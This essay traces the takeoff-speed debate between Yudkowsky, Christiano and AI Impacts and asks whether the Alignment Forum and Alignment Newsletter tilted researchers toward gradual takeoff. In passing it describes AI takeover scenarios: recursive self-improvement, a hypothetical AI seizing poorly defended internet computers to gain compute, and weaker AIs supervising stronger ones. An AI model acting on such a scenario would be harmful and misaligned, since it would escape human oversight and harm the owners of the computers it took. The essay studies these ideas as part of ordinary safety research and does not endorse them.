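# The Alignment Forum, the Alignment Newsletter and the spread of gradual-takeoff arguments

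## The takeoff dispute and what it would mean to favour a side

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. The field gained two shared channels in 2018. The Alignment Forum is a members' discussion site, and the Alignment Newsletter was a digest in which the researcher Rohin Shah summarised new work and gave his opinion on it. In the following years, many researchers came to believe that AI would progress gradually. It is harder to establish whether the two channels helped persuade them.

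The old question is whether takeoff, the period in which AI approaches roughly human-level ability and then goes far beyond it, will be continuous or discontinuous. In a continuous takeoff (also called "gradual" or "slow"), progress makes no sudden break from earlier trends, so slightly weaker systems come first and change the world before stronger ones arrive. In a discontinuous takeoff, ability or its rate of growth suddenly jumps above the earlier trend. The best-known defenders of a jump, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They expected dangerous ability to arrive abruptly and methods tested on weak systems to fail when it did.

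### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley date the main public argument to late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008) begins with two ways of holding a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects a steady sum, so total earnings grow linearly, y = mt. An owner who reinvests it earns in proportion to what is already there, dy/dt = my, so the investment grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Human technology has grown while the brains behind it stayed much the same, but an AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would use its gains to make further gains, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to peter out, as improvements stopped yielding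 further improvements, or to produce runaway growth, because a gradual course between the two would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

One reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast from slow. This is true of the equation, but Yudkowsky had said he was not trying to calculate the trajectory. He told another critic he was claiming only that the range of speeds humans would find comfortable is small, and that an AI's growth will probably be too slow or too fast to fall within it.

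The second argument in *Hard Takeoff* comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build reactors and write software. Yudkowsky says this "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, past which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He made the claim tentatively, granting that the two lineages had been apart long enough for many adaptations to build up, and that the comparison might not apply to machines that people design.

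Yudkowsky also described ways in which an AI's circumstances could change overnight. In one example, a program running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years, but then it seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times better at improving itself, each later improvement also runs on all that hardware. He compared this to piling up uranium, where the same physics produces little below a critical mass and a chain reaction above it. His 2013 paper, outlined in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the issue as one of returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it reinvests. The paper discussed the human–chimpanzee gap at length, including how much of it reflects individual intelligence.

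### Christiano's reply and the AI Impacts survey

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the most influential answer, *Takeoff speeds*, on 24 February 2018. Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody usually makes the worse version first. If an AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would still transform the economy and military power, then the world will already be changing fast before the most powerful systems exist.

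Most of the essay discusses reasons why AI might be an exception. On chimpanzees, Christiano replied that evolution was hardly selecting for science or technology. A trait that isn't being selected for can improve suddenly when selection happens to shift towards it. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time and would pick up easy gains as they appeared. Christiano also expected an AI that was mediocre at recursive self-improvement to come before one that was great at it, and the mediocre one would already be speeding up research. To the worry about one enormous training run, Christiano replied that someone would have found it worth paying for a run half the size six months earlier.

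The recurring argument has an obvious weakness. "Before" could mean five years or five days, and near a critical mass a tiny difference in the inputs makes a huge difference in the output. Yudkowsky pressed this point in a 2021 debate with Christiano. Christiano was only moderately confident himself, giving a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about the debate.

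The day before Christiano's essay appeared, the research project AI Impacts published a survey of the arguments, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The survey measures a jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. Chess programs, for instance, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. AI Impacts had verified around five across all technologies and knew of several other likely cases.

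The survey then goes through eleven arguments that AGI would be special. On recursive self-improvement, it says each round would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people living through it might not notice the difference. AI Impacts answered that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world, and asked for quantitative models showing that this one would.

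Another argument was that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold of usefulness, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it.

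None of the eleven arguments convinced the project's researchers, but they called the question open and listed, for most of the arguments, what evidence would change their minds. Their verdict depends heavily on the low base rate, so anyone who thinks AGI has little in common with chess programs and guns has less reason to accept it.

### A test in growth rates

Christiano wanted a version of the claim that events could refute, and chose world output. The takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The matching annual growth rate for a doubling time of T years is 2^(1/T) − 1:

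| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (about the recent rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth can fit Christiano's view without staying at 19% a year, since four successive years of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% also double the economy. If the world economy instead grows at 3% a year until some AI project succeeds, and output then doubles within months, his view is wrong.

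"Slow" is a strange name for the first of these worlds, which fits a generation's growth into four years, with faster doublings to follow. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's scenario as much faster than any mainstream view of AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasts, uses Mount Everest to illustrate that a continuous slope can still be very steep. Davidson forecast a continuous takeoff in which AI would go from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

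History gives the test some support, though over longer periods. In work for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The apparent exception is the three centuries after 1300, when output doubled without having doubled in the preceding 1,200 years. But output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300, and it did double in the 1,200 years up to 1200, so Kokotajlo did not count this as a true exception.

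*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI's path. Suppose AI makes up 0.2% of the economy and grows tenfold every year without a break in trend, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output then rises by about 5%, 20% and 146% in successive years. It grows by only about a third in the four years before the 146% rise, so the first one-year doubling has no four-year doubling before it. Christiano's test would therefore classify the takeoff as fast, even though AI grew smoothly. Difficulties like this led to later attempts to redefine takeoff.

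### Why researchers cared

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects what is worth working on now. According to the reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if progress is continuous, people will see that something enormous is under way before it becomes catastrophic. They can study systems a little below human level, correct their mistakes, and involve governments. If progress jumps, they won't have that warning or practice, so the theory has to be right beforehand.

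Some technical safety methods depend on AI progress being continuous, such as proposals in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then helps to supervise the next. The LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that this could work even in a fast takeoff if each step is small, but that a jump would leave the supervisor too far behind to oversee the new system. Continuous progress would not guarantee safety, however. Warnings help only if people act on them, and the post acknowledges that a project with a long enough lead could still overtake everyone else.

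This is why the takeoff dispute became tied to a choice between research programmes. Prosaic alignment, Christiano's term, is work on aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is and how to make it reliable. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* covers decision theory, logical uncertainty (reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) and Vingean reflection (how a reasoner can trust a successor smarter than itself). MIRI chose formal problems because so little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work.

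People who expected continuity tended to do prosaic work, and people who expected a jump tended to value foundations, but views on takeoff and views on research do not imply each other. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff that would start from uploaded human brains, a route very different from today's machine learning. AI Impacts recorded the suggestion that deep learning may already be the one algorithm that intelligence needs, lacking only hardware and adjustment, and noted that some people expect a jump from that too. MIRI did not treat the two views as inseparable either. A 2016 update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, to run in parallel with agent foundations. A large number of posts about prosaic alignment is therefore poor evidence that a channel favoured continuous takeoff.

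### Four ways a channel can lean

A channel's contents can come to favour one side in four ways, and each leaves different traces.

Admission covers the rules on who may post, comment and vote. The evidence is the written rules, the membership list and the record of unsuccessful applications. The rules favoured one side if they were more likely to exclude people on the other side, or gave their votes less weight. If researchers who expected a jump could post freely but chose not to, the rules do not explain their absence. That explanation needs checking for the Alignment Forum because it replaced a 2015 forum built by MIRI.

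A count of what appeared in a newsletter cannot show whether its editor favoured one side when choosing which works to pass on or highlight. Suppose one side writes twenty relevant pieces in a year and the other writes two, and the newsletter carries ten from the first side and one from the second. Readers see ten times as many pieces from the first side, although the editor included half of each side's work. Showing that the editor favoured a side requires a list of the available pieces and a difference in inclusion rates that quality or relevance does not explain.

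Restatement means summarising someone else's argument and adding an opinion. It can be checked for bias by comparing the summary with the original and looking for dropped qualifications, claims made stronger or weaker, and reasons replaced by other reasons. Every summary loses something, so a single error is weak evidence of bias, but repeated errors against the same side show a lean. A complaint from the original author is useful evidence about one summary, though authors seldom complain about mistakes in their favour. An editor's opinion can persuade readers without distorting the argument if it is clearly labelled as opinion.

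That leaves supply, meaning what each side published, which limited what any channel could carry. In February 2018 the supply was lopsided. Two long, organised treatments of the case against a jump appeared within two days, while much of the case for one was in blog posts from 2008 and a 2013 paper. Some of the case for a jump had not been published at all. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which introduced the survey, gives as one reason for writing it that the evidence often seemed to be in personal conversations. Even a fair editor working from the published material would have produced a channel that leaned towards continuity.

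Proof that the Forum or the Newsletter favoured one side would not show that any reader changed their mind because of it. To find that out, one would want readers' views from before and after, or their own accounts of what persuaded them. Such proof also would not settle who was right about takeoff, because an editor who passes on the better arguments will favour whichever side has them.

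## The Alignment Forum replaces a MIRI forum, 2018

The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site that MIRI had made for its own research programme. MIRI opened the earlier site to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use. A notice titled *New forum for MIRI research* announced it on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory. Christiano also wrote an early post there, on stable self-improvement.

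The old forum covered few subjects. *Welcome, new contributors!*, the post that opened it to outsiders, lists six topics from MIRI's agenda, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility (building an AI that lets its developers correct it). Moderators could close discussions of general machine learning, futurism or existential risk unless they bore directly on the listed topics. Arguments about takeoff would usually have been off-topic. When the site closed, MIRI gave up a place to discuss its mathematics, but it had not been using the site to argue for a jump in AI capabilities.

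Under the plan for the old forum, anyone could sign in with a Facebook account and submit a link, but the public would see it only after two members had "liked" it. People who submitted a few good pieces of their own would then be invited to become members. The Alignment Forum kept the principle that everyone can read, while existing members decide which newcomers' work deserves attention.

### Why the founders wanted a new site

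The LessWrong team announced a beta version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched the finished site on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. They replaced the MIRI forum partly because its design made it hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. The founders also said that agent foundations was "one particular paradigm" for alignment, and that researchers working in other paradigms needed to be in contact. OpenAI, DeepMind and Christiano had blogs, and LessWrong had open discussion, but the founders thought none of these suited a conversation among the 50 to 100 people who worked in the field.

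Seven years later Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs both LessWrong and the Forum, gave another reason for creating the Forum. It said that in 2017 newcomers could barely learn the field from public writing and had to rely on conversations with a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Christiano. The Forum was supposed to put those ideas in writing. This account comes from a fundraising appeal, but in 2018 AI Impacts had made a similar remark about the takeoff evidence. If the account is right, moving the discussion to a public site would help whichever side was readier to write down its arguments, even if the rules were fair.

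### Members, votes and copied posts

At launch, only members could post and comment directly on the Forum. The 50 to 100 members worked at or with organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The founders said they would add members rarely and slowly. They planned to have a moderator from each of those four organisations who could invite others, but had not confirmed any when the site opened.

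Everything members wrote on the Forum also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Those replies stayed off the Forum unless a member or administrator promoted them. Members could also promote LessWrong posts. Once they had promoted an outsider's post or reply, that person could vote on the Forum but still couldn't post there freely.

Each site kept its own karma, the score that posts, comments and users earn from readers' votes. LessWrong displayed both scores, while the Forum displayed only its own, which the founders wanted to reflect the opinions of technical researchers. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's blog, that the software would recommend outsiders to the moderators as possible members if existing members often promoted their work and gave it a lot of karma.

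None of these rules mentioned takeoff or gave any research programme extra votes. If the first members favoured one view of takeoff, the rules could still have preserved that lean, because members' judgements affected which outside work appeared, how highly it ranked and who might join next. Showing that this happened would require a record of what the first members believed about takeoff, and the founders' published results from their survey of invitees don't include one.

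Some LessWrong users disliked the system from the start. In the beta thread, one complained of "even more explicit status stratification on LW", since only people approved by moderators got votes on the Forum and the omega symbol that marked its content. The user liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised communities, but asked the developers to at least hide the ranking from everyone else.

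A later critic thought the ranking could distort people's beliefs. Readers can hardly help noticing status, the critic argued, so they would take members for the officially approved experts. The membership list seemed to represent one viewpoint much better than it represented the field. If that was right, newcomers might have picked up a belief about takeoff because members held it. But the critic called the viewpoint only "viewpoint X", a phrase borrowed from Shah, so we can't tell whether it included a gradual takeoff.

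### What the first invitees wanted to read

The founders surveyed the people they had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. Respondents imagined seeing one post a day and rated how often they would want each kind of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three or four months, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Type of content | Mean score |
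|---|---|
| New theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and the reasons for different agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
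| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical AGI forecasting with no unusual relevance to alignment | 2.2 |

The invitees wanted theory and machine-learning work about equally. With 34 respondents, a difference of 0.2 is too small to show a preference, and the first item combines MIRI's theory with CHAI's. Still, a group trying to move away from MIRI's subjects would probably have shown less interest in theory.

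Takeoff had no category of its own, so it is less clear how much the invitees wanted to read about it. They may have counted an essay such as Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* as discussion of core background questions, which they wanted a little more often than once every month or two, or as general forecasting, which they wanted only every few months. But the forecasting item covered only work without special relevance to alignment. An argument that used takeoff to support a research agenda could belong with the methods and background assumptions, at 4.1.

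The survey suggests modest demand for takeoff arguments in themselves and stronger demand for them as reasons to prefer one research agenda to another. Nothing in it suggests that respondents wanted to hear more from one side than the other.

### Three introductions to alignment

The founders arranged three series of posts (called "sequences" on LessWrong) for newcomers. They released about one post a day over the following weeks, starting with *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI.

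*Embedded Agency* is about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, a subject close to those of the old forum. A simple mathematical model puts a clear boundary between an agent and its environment. In a real machine that boundary is blurred because the machine can act on its own hardware and so change how it reasons later, as *Welcome, new contributors!* had explained in 2015. Newcomers who started with *Embedded Agency* would learn to assume that the existing theory of agents lacks some basic parts. Such gaps are a reason to do MIRI's kind of research, but they are compatible with either kind of takeoff.

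*Value Learning*, which Shah wrote and compiled while at CHAI, asked how a machine could learn what people want. The old forum had also covered this topic. People have never managed to specify human values completely and may need a machine's help to do it, and this problem exists however quickly AI improves.

The third sequence was more closely connected to the takeoff dispute. In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) collected 23 posts on his approach to alignment, most of which he wrote himself. A week before the Forum's launch, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) introduced a version for tasks too complicated for people to demonstrate or grade. People instead show how to break a task into simpler ones, and this provides the training signal. At that point OpenAI had tried it only on simple algorithmic problems. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*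 summarises the broader plan as having each aligned AI help build a slightly smarter one.

The sequence's opening part included the post "Prosaic AI alignment", so newcomers encountered a programme that started from machine learning and approached very capable AI in small steps. Readers who accepted this approach might well find a continuous takeoff more natural. But the programme doesn't show that takeoff will be continuous, since developers might plan small steps and find that one was large.

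Christiano also left out *Takeoff speeds*, his main argument about takeoff, which was eight months old by then. The sequence's 23 posts also omit Yudkowsky's criticism of the amplification proposal, which had appeared on LessWrong in May 2018. Researchers normally leave out critics' posts when introducing their own work, but anyone who read only the sequence would have missed the best-known objection from MIRI's side.

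The sequences made the field easier to enter. Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Shah as saying in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". By that estimate, nearly all the useful public teaching material had come with the Forum, so its choice of introductions could have mattered a good deal to people who entered the field in those years.

### How much of it was still MIRI's

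MIRI no longer owned the main technical forum. Researchers outside MIRI wrote two of the three launch sequences, and three of the four planned moderators would also come from outside. The Forum also allowed subjects that the old site had excluded, including takeoff. Both sides of the takeoff debate could use it, so Yudkowsky's colleagues could now post arguments for a sudden takeoff on the same site as their mathematics.

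Habryka thanked MIRI for helping to build the new site, and the developers worked with it to import everything from the old forum and redirect the old links. During the beta, participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posting them. So many posts arrived at once that several readers complained they couldn't digest them. The organisers had not expected so many, because a similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts.

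This is poor evidence that the Forum's admission rules favoured gradual takeoff. MIRI's researchers were among the first members and could post without review, so if they wrote little about takeoff there before the debates the Forum hosted in 2021, the rules were not the reason.

The new forum probably had a weaker effect, which was to reduce MIRI's share of its own readers' attention. Regular readers of the old forum saw little besides posts about MIRI's questions. On the new one they also saw Christiano's work and Shah's, including the newsletter, which Shah copied there. This shift in attention is what the founders meant by bringing the paradigms into contact, and it would have happened even if they had treated every argument about takeoff alike.

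### An unsuccessful applicant and a new way in

Rejected applications could also show whether the Forum favoured particular views. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside machine-learning systems) described applying three times without getting an answer. The student had written a large review of interpretability papers with a Forum member, and when it appeared on the Forum, only the member could answer comments there. About six months after first applying, the student learned that the usual way to become a member was to post on LessWrong, and the moderators still declined to offer membership.

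A member of the Forum's team replied with an apology and said the inability to reply was partly a software bug, because the site let only a post's first author do so. But the team defended the high bar for membership, because any member could promote other people's work, which made the role more like a curator's than an author's. Researchers had also told the team, almost unanimously, that they would not take part in an open online forum. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough users, and many of the researchers the team wanted already read LessWrong.

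The student objected that academics might not want to publish on LessWrong, a site about "rationality", in order to reach a site about AI safety. If that put people off, it probably excluded more machine-learning academics than people from MIRI's circle, who were used to LessWrong. The invitees didn't mind the connection, averaging 3.7 on a scale where 3 meant that it would not affect how much they contributed, with only one answering below 3. But that average leaves out people who would never have accepted an invitation or never got one. This applicant worked on machine learning, so the case doesn't support the idea that the Forum kept out MIRI's allies.

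In its reply, the team had argued against a submission queue because reviewing takes a lot of work and authors get no response while they wait. By August 2021 it had introduced a queue that avoided the second problem. Non-members could submit posts and comments directly to the Forum, and these appeared on LessWrong immediately. The reviewers promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least a sentence.

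The team published these rules in *Welcome & FAQ!* as the Forum neared its third anniversary. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and eight or nine comments a day. The 34 survey respondents had predicted that together they would write about one post and 3.2 comments a day, so most of the difference may be due to the larger number of contributors. Full membership had not grown with the number of contributors and was still 50 to 100. A board of representatives from the main alignment organisations and some independent members oversaw major decisions.

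The FAQ also names three of the Forum's most highly rated posts. *Embedded Agents* is from MIRI's launch sequence. Christiano's *What failure looks like* described people losing control of AI without the sudden takeover that MIRI feared. *Are we in an AI overhang?* considered whether a burst of spending on existing methods could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### The Forum in 2025 and 2026

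The rules have hardly changed since. In September 2026 the Forum's page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still had its 2021 text, which sent newcomers to the three launch sequences and a fourth by the researcher Richard Ngo. Users had been complaining about the list for years. One had started with *Embedded Agency* in late 2021 because it came first, and found the illustrated version a confusing introduction. Another pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability and that Christiano had moved beyond iterated amplification. A third newcomer, who reached Christiano's sequence through the same page, posted the question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

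The Forum depends on the finances of its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which said in December 2025 that it needed about $2 million for the following year and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155. Lightcone's moderators also faced a large number of AI-written submissions to LessWrong, where the amount of new content had more than tripled. This makes the Forum's filter more useful than it was in 2018, but also more work to run.

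Researchers still post on the Forum, and in 2026 it carried a monthly digest of new papers, *AI Safety at the Frontier*. But it has not become the single hub for the field that its founders hoped for. One LessWrong user argued that the Forum's bar is so high that LessWrong has become the real alignment forum. In April 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new research journal, wrote that no existing venue had a strong claim to be the main one. They praised the speed of publishing on sites like the Forum, but said that all except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They had a competing venue to promote, but the 2021 dispute had already shown how much the Forum relied on a small group of busy members to notice good work. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. It pays its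 reviewers, and Christiano is on its advisory board.

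## How the Alignment Newsletter chose and summarised work

The Alignment Newsletter relied mostly on Rohin Shah, who started it as a doctoral student at CHAI, to pick out good work, whereas the Forum relied on its members. Much of the evidence that the newsletter favoured one side comes from Shah himself, because he wrote openly about his leanings.

### From a reading list to issue 173

According to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that the group take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already collected papers for himself, so he volunteered to do it for everyone, and he added short summaries to help his colleagues decide what to read. By the fourth internal issue he had more links than he could summarise, and he began sending some without summaries. He made the newsletter public after almost two months. The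 first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went only to Shah and one test recipient, but after he announced it, the list grew to 141 people within a week.

Each issue took Rohin Shah about 15 hours, or 700 to 800 hours over the first year. He would have spent around half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks soon joined to cover robustness and uncertainty in machine learning.

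Even with their help, the newsletter dropped to one issue a fortnight in the summer of 2019. That August, Shah asked for contributors who would each write at least 20 summaries, possibly for pay (*Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, 2019). A month later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers, a formal application process and a new publisher, Georg Arndt. Weekly issues resumed, but by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was still producing most of the content.

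The newsletter stopped without an announcement. In issue #172, in July 2022, Shah apologised for a gap of several months and said he had become a bit tired of writing it. He intended to continue, though probably not every week. He then published #173, about DeepMind's recent language models. Robert Miles, who recorded the audio edition, released his recording of #173 on 21 July 2022, and it is still the latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The list of issues on LessWrong, which Shah began in August 2018 (*Alignment Newsletter*), also ends at #173.

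### What an entry contained

Shah liked to say that he maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally emailed people the week's changes. The spreadsheet sorted papers by subject and held his summaries and opinions, and a script turned the new rows into an email. He consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper.

Other people built on this collection. In a later issue, Shah recommended AI Safety Papers, an app by Ozzie Gooen that he believed contained every article the newsletter had covered up to a certain date. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a statistical map of the field, used 420 of the summaries. Shah's choices therefore had some influence on what people later found when they searched the literature.

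In 2021 he explained how he picked articles, warning that his habits might change. An article had to contain an idea new to the newsletter, with enough evidence to convince him that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. For the much larger amount of work that was merely relevant to alignment, he relied on quick judgements about how exciting a paper was likely to be.

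The best-known part of each issue was the highlights at the top. Shah chose these by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading the piece. He said, for example, that a paper full of practical tips for training AI on human feedback might be excellent and have a large effect, but he probably wouldn't highlight it because many alignment researchers never train such systems.

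Most entries then had a summary and a separate paragraph headed "Rohin's opinion". The summary was supposed to contain only claims the original authors would agree with. Shah usually left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. When he kept one, he normally disagreed with it in the opinion, but sometimes didn't if he had made the objection in an earlier issue or it would take too long to explain. He often showed authors the text first, and they were usually happy with it apart from small corrections.

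Shah's habit of leaving out side remarks he thought mistaken could bias the newsletter in a way that authors checking their summaries would miss. If an essay about supervising AI systems mentioned in passing that takeoff would be sudden, Shah could drop the remark because he disagreed with it, and the authors could approve the summary because everything in it was true to their essay. Readers would not learn that these authors expected a sudden takeoff. Repeated over many issues, such cuts would make the field's views look closer to Shah's than they were. How much this mattered for takeoff depends on how often the subject came up as a side remark.

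The requirement that work be new also put one side at a disadvantage, as it would have in any weekly digest of new work. Shah noted in 2019 that his spreadsheet had no content from before 2018. Most of Yudkowsky's published case for a jump was older than that, so the newsletter would cover it only when somebody wrote something new about it. Christiano and AI Impacts also published their replies before the first public issue, but only about six weeks before, and people were still beginning to respond to them when it came out.

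### Who read it

In April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that technical safety researchers and people in AI strategy and policy would account for only 100 to 200 of these, even if most people in both groups had signed up. He drew 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject, and he couldn't easily find another five. The rest were students, people at AI start-ups and people with a general interest. He had met eight of the 25.

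Two years later the subscriber list had almost tripled, although Shah had not advertised it. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People who opened it | about 450 | about 950 |
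| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People who clicked on a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The last row follows from the two rates. The number of people opening an issue doubled, but the number clicking through to an original article hardly changed. In 2021 only about one in ten of those who opened an issue clicked on anything. Some of the others had presumably read the articles already or found them elsewhere. Shah had also begun writing summaries that people could learn from without opening the original, and he thought this was one reason the share who clicked had dropped. Many readers therefore probably saw only his summary of the argument.

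Readers rated the summaries as the most useful part of the newsletter, although in 2019 Shah had called the opinions "probably the key feature". Shah surveyed readers in 2021 and received 66 responses, with people in the field more likely to answer than the typical subscriber. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ordinary summaries averaged 4.27, the highlights 4.02 and the opinions 3.95, while the newsletter as a whole scored 4.47. These ratings of usefulness don't measure how far the opinions persuaded anyone. Many respondents said the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that had not appeared on the Alignment Forum.

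### Shah's own evidence of a lean

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah asked which of his ideas might spread simply because he kept repeating them. He thought the most obvious one was "my general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought arguments like Yudkowsky's to a wide audience.

Shah did not define the paradigm there. It probably included the expectation of a sudden jump, but it also included ideas such as treating a powerful AI as a single agent with a fixed goal. A subscriber could have accepted Shah's doubts about that idea without changing their mind about takeoff. Shah was still sceptical in June 2026, when he was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no compelling argument for catastrophic misalignment as the default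 outcome, and that he expected people to see many of the problems in advance.

Shah also wrote in 2019 that he often failed to cover good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. When a reader asked for a yearly digest of the best papers, he suggested starting from someone else's annual review of the field, since it might include an agent-foundations paper he had not summarised.

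This omission put MIRI's research programme at a disadvantage. Any effect on beliefs about takeoff was probably indirect. Newcomers who rarely saw MIRI's mathematics may have thought less of its researchers, and so given less weight to their expectations about AI.

In 2021 Shah wrote that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and that he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. His views had changed every couple of months during the newsletter's first year, but they settled soon afterwards, and from then on he was filling in the details of a framework. He covered fewer articles in each issue and explained them at greater length. He said that other researchers would probably have chosen quite a different set, and that the newsletter had become a less good source for an overview of the field.

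He had also stopped listing papers he didn't have time to summarise, because hardly anyone seemed to click on those links. Readers who relied only on the email would therefore not have known about those papers.

It is hard to say how much this selection affected arguments about takeoff. Shah still meant to include nearly every good piece directly about alignment, so his preference for congenial work probably mattered most for machine-learning papers less closely related to the subject. An essay about how AI might take over would usually have counted as directly relevant. But Shah also had to judge whether each essay was good, partly by whether its evidence convinced him. An editor who found the case for a jump unconvincing could apply that test in good faith and still leave out more essays arguing for one.

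### What limited the lean

Shah thought papers were too positive because people write them about ideas they already think important. He included separate opinions so that a researcher who hadn't done the work could put the results in perspective. Readers could also see from the heading whose view they were getting. He worried that his own posts lacked this outside perspective, since he summarised them himself, and he saw no easy solution.

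He also covered MIRI's work at length. Issue #127 was entirely about Cartesian frames, a formalism by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant for ways of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. Issue #127 has the fifth-highest score of any regular issue on LessWrong. Issue #163 led with finite factored sets, Garrabrant's later work on inferring cause and time from data, and issue #75 led with thoughts from a MIRI employee. Issue #171 set out the disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists". Shah therefore did cover people he disagreed with, although Garrabrant's mathematics has little to do with takeoff.

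From the beginning, Shah avoided strongly criticising individual pieces of research. He had found that his objections were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding. When he had a poor impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to the authors would improve it. He also didn't want to alienate people, and he thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of people thinking about AI safety. He therefore tried to include opinions he disagreed with and to avoid attacking weak versions of them.

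Shah put his stronger criticisms in a private edition for CHAI, and a script removed them from the public one. He recognised that leaving out some of what he believed might give readers a false impression, and that disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. But he thought the arguments could take place elsewhere, such as on the Forum or in conversation.

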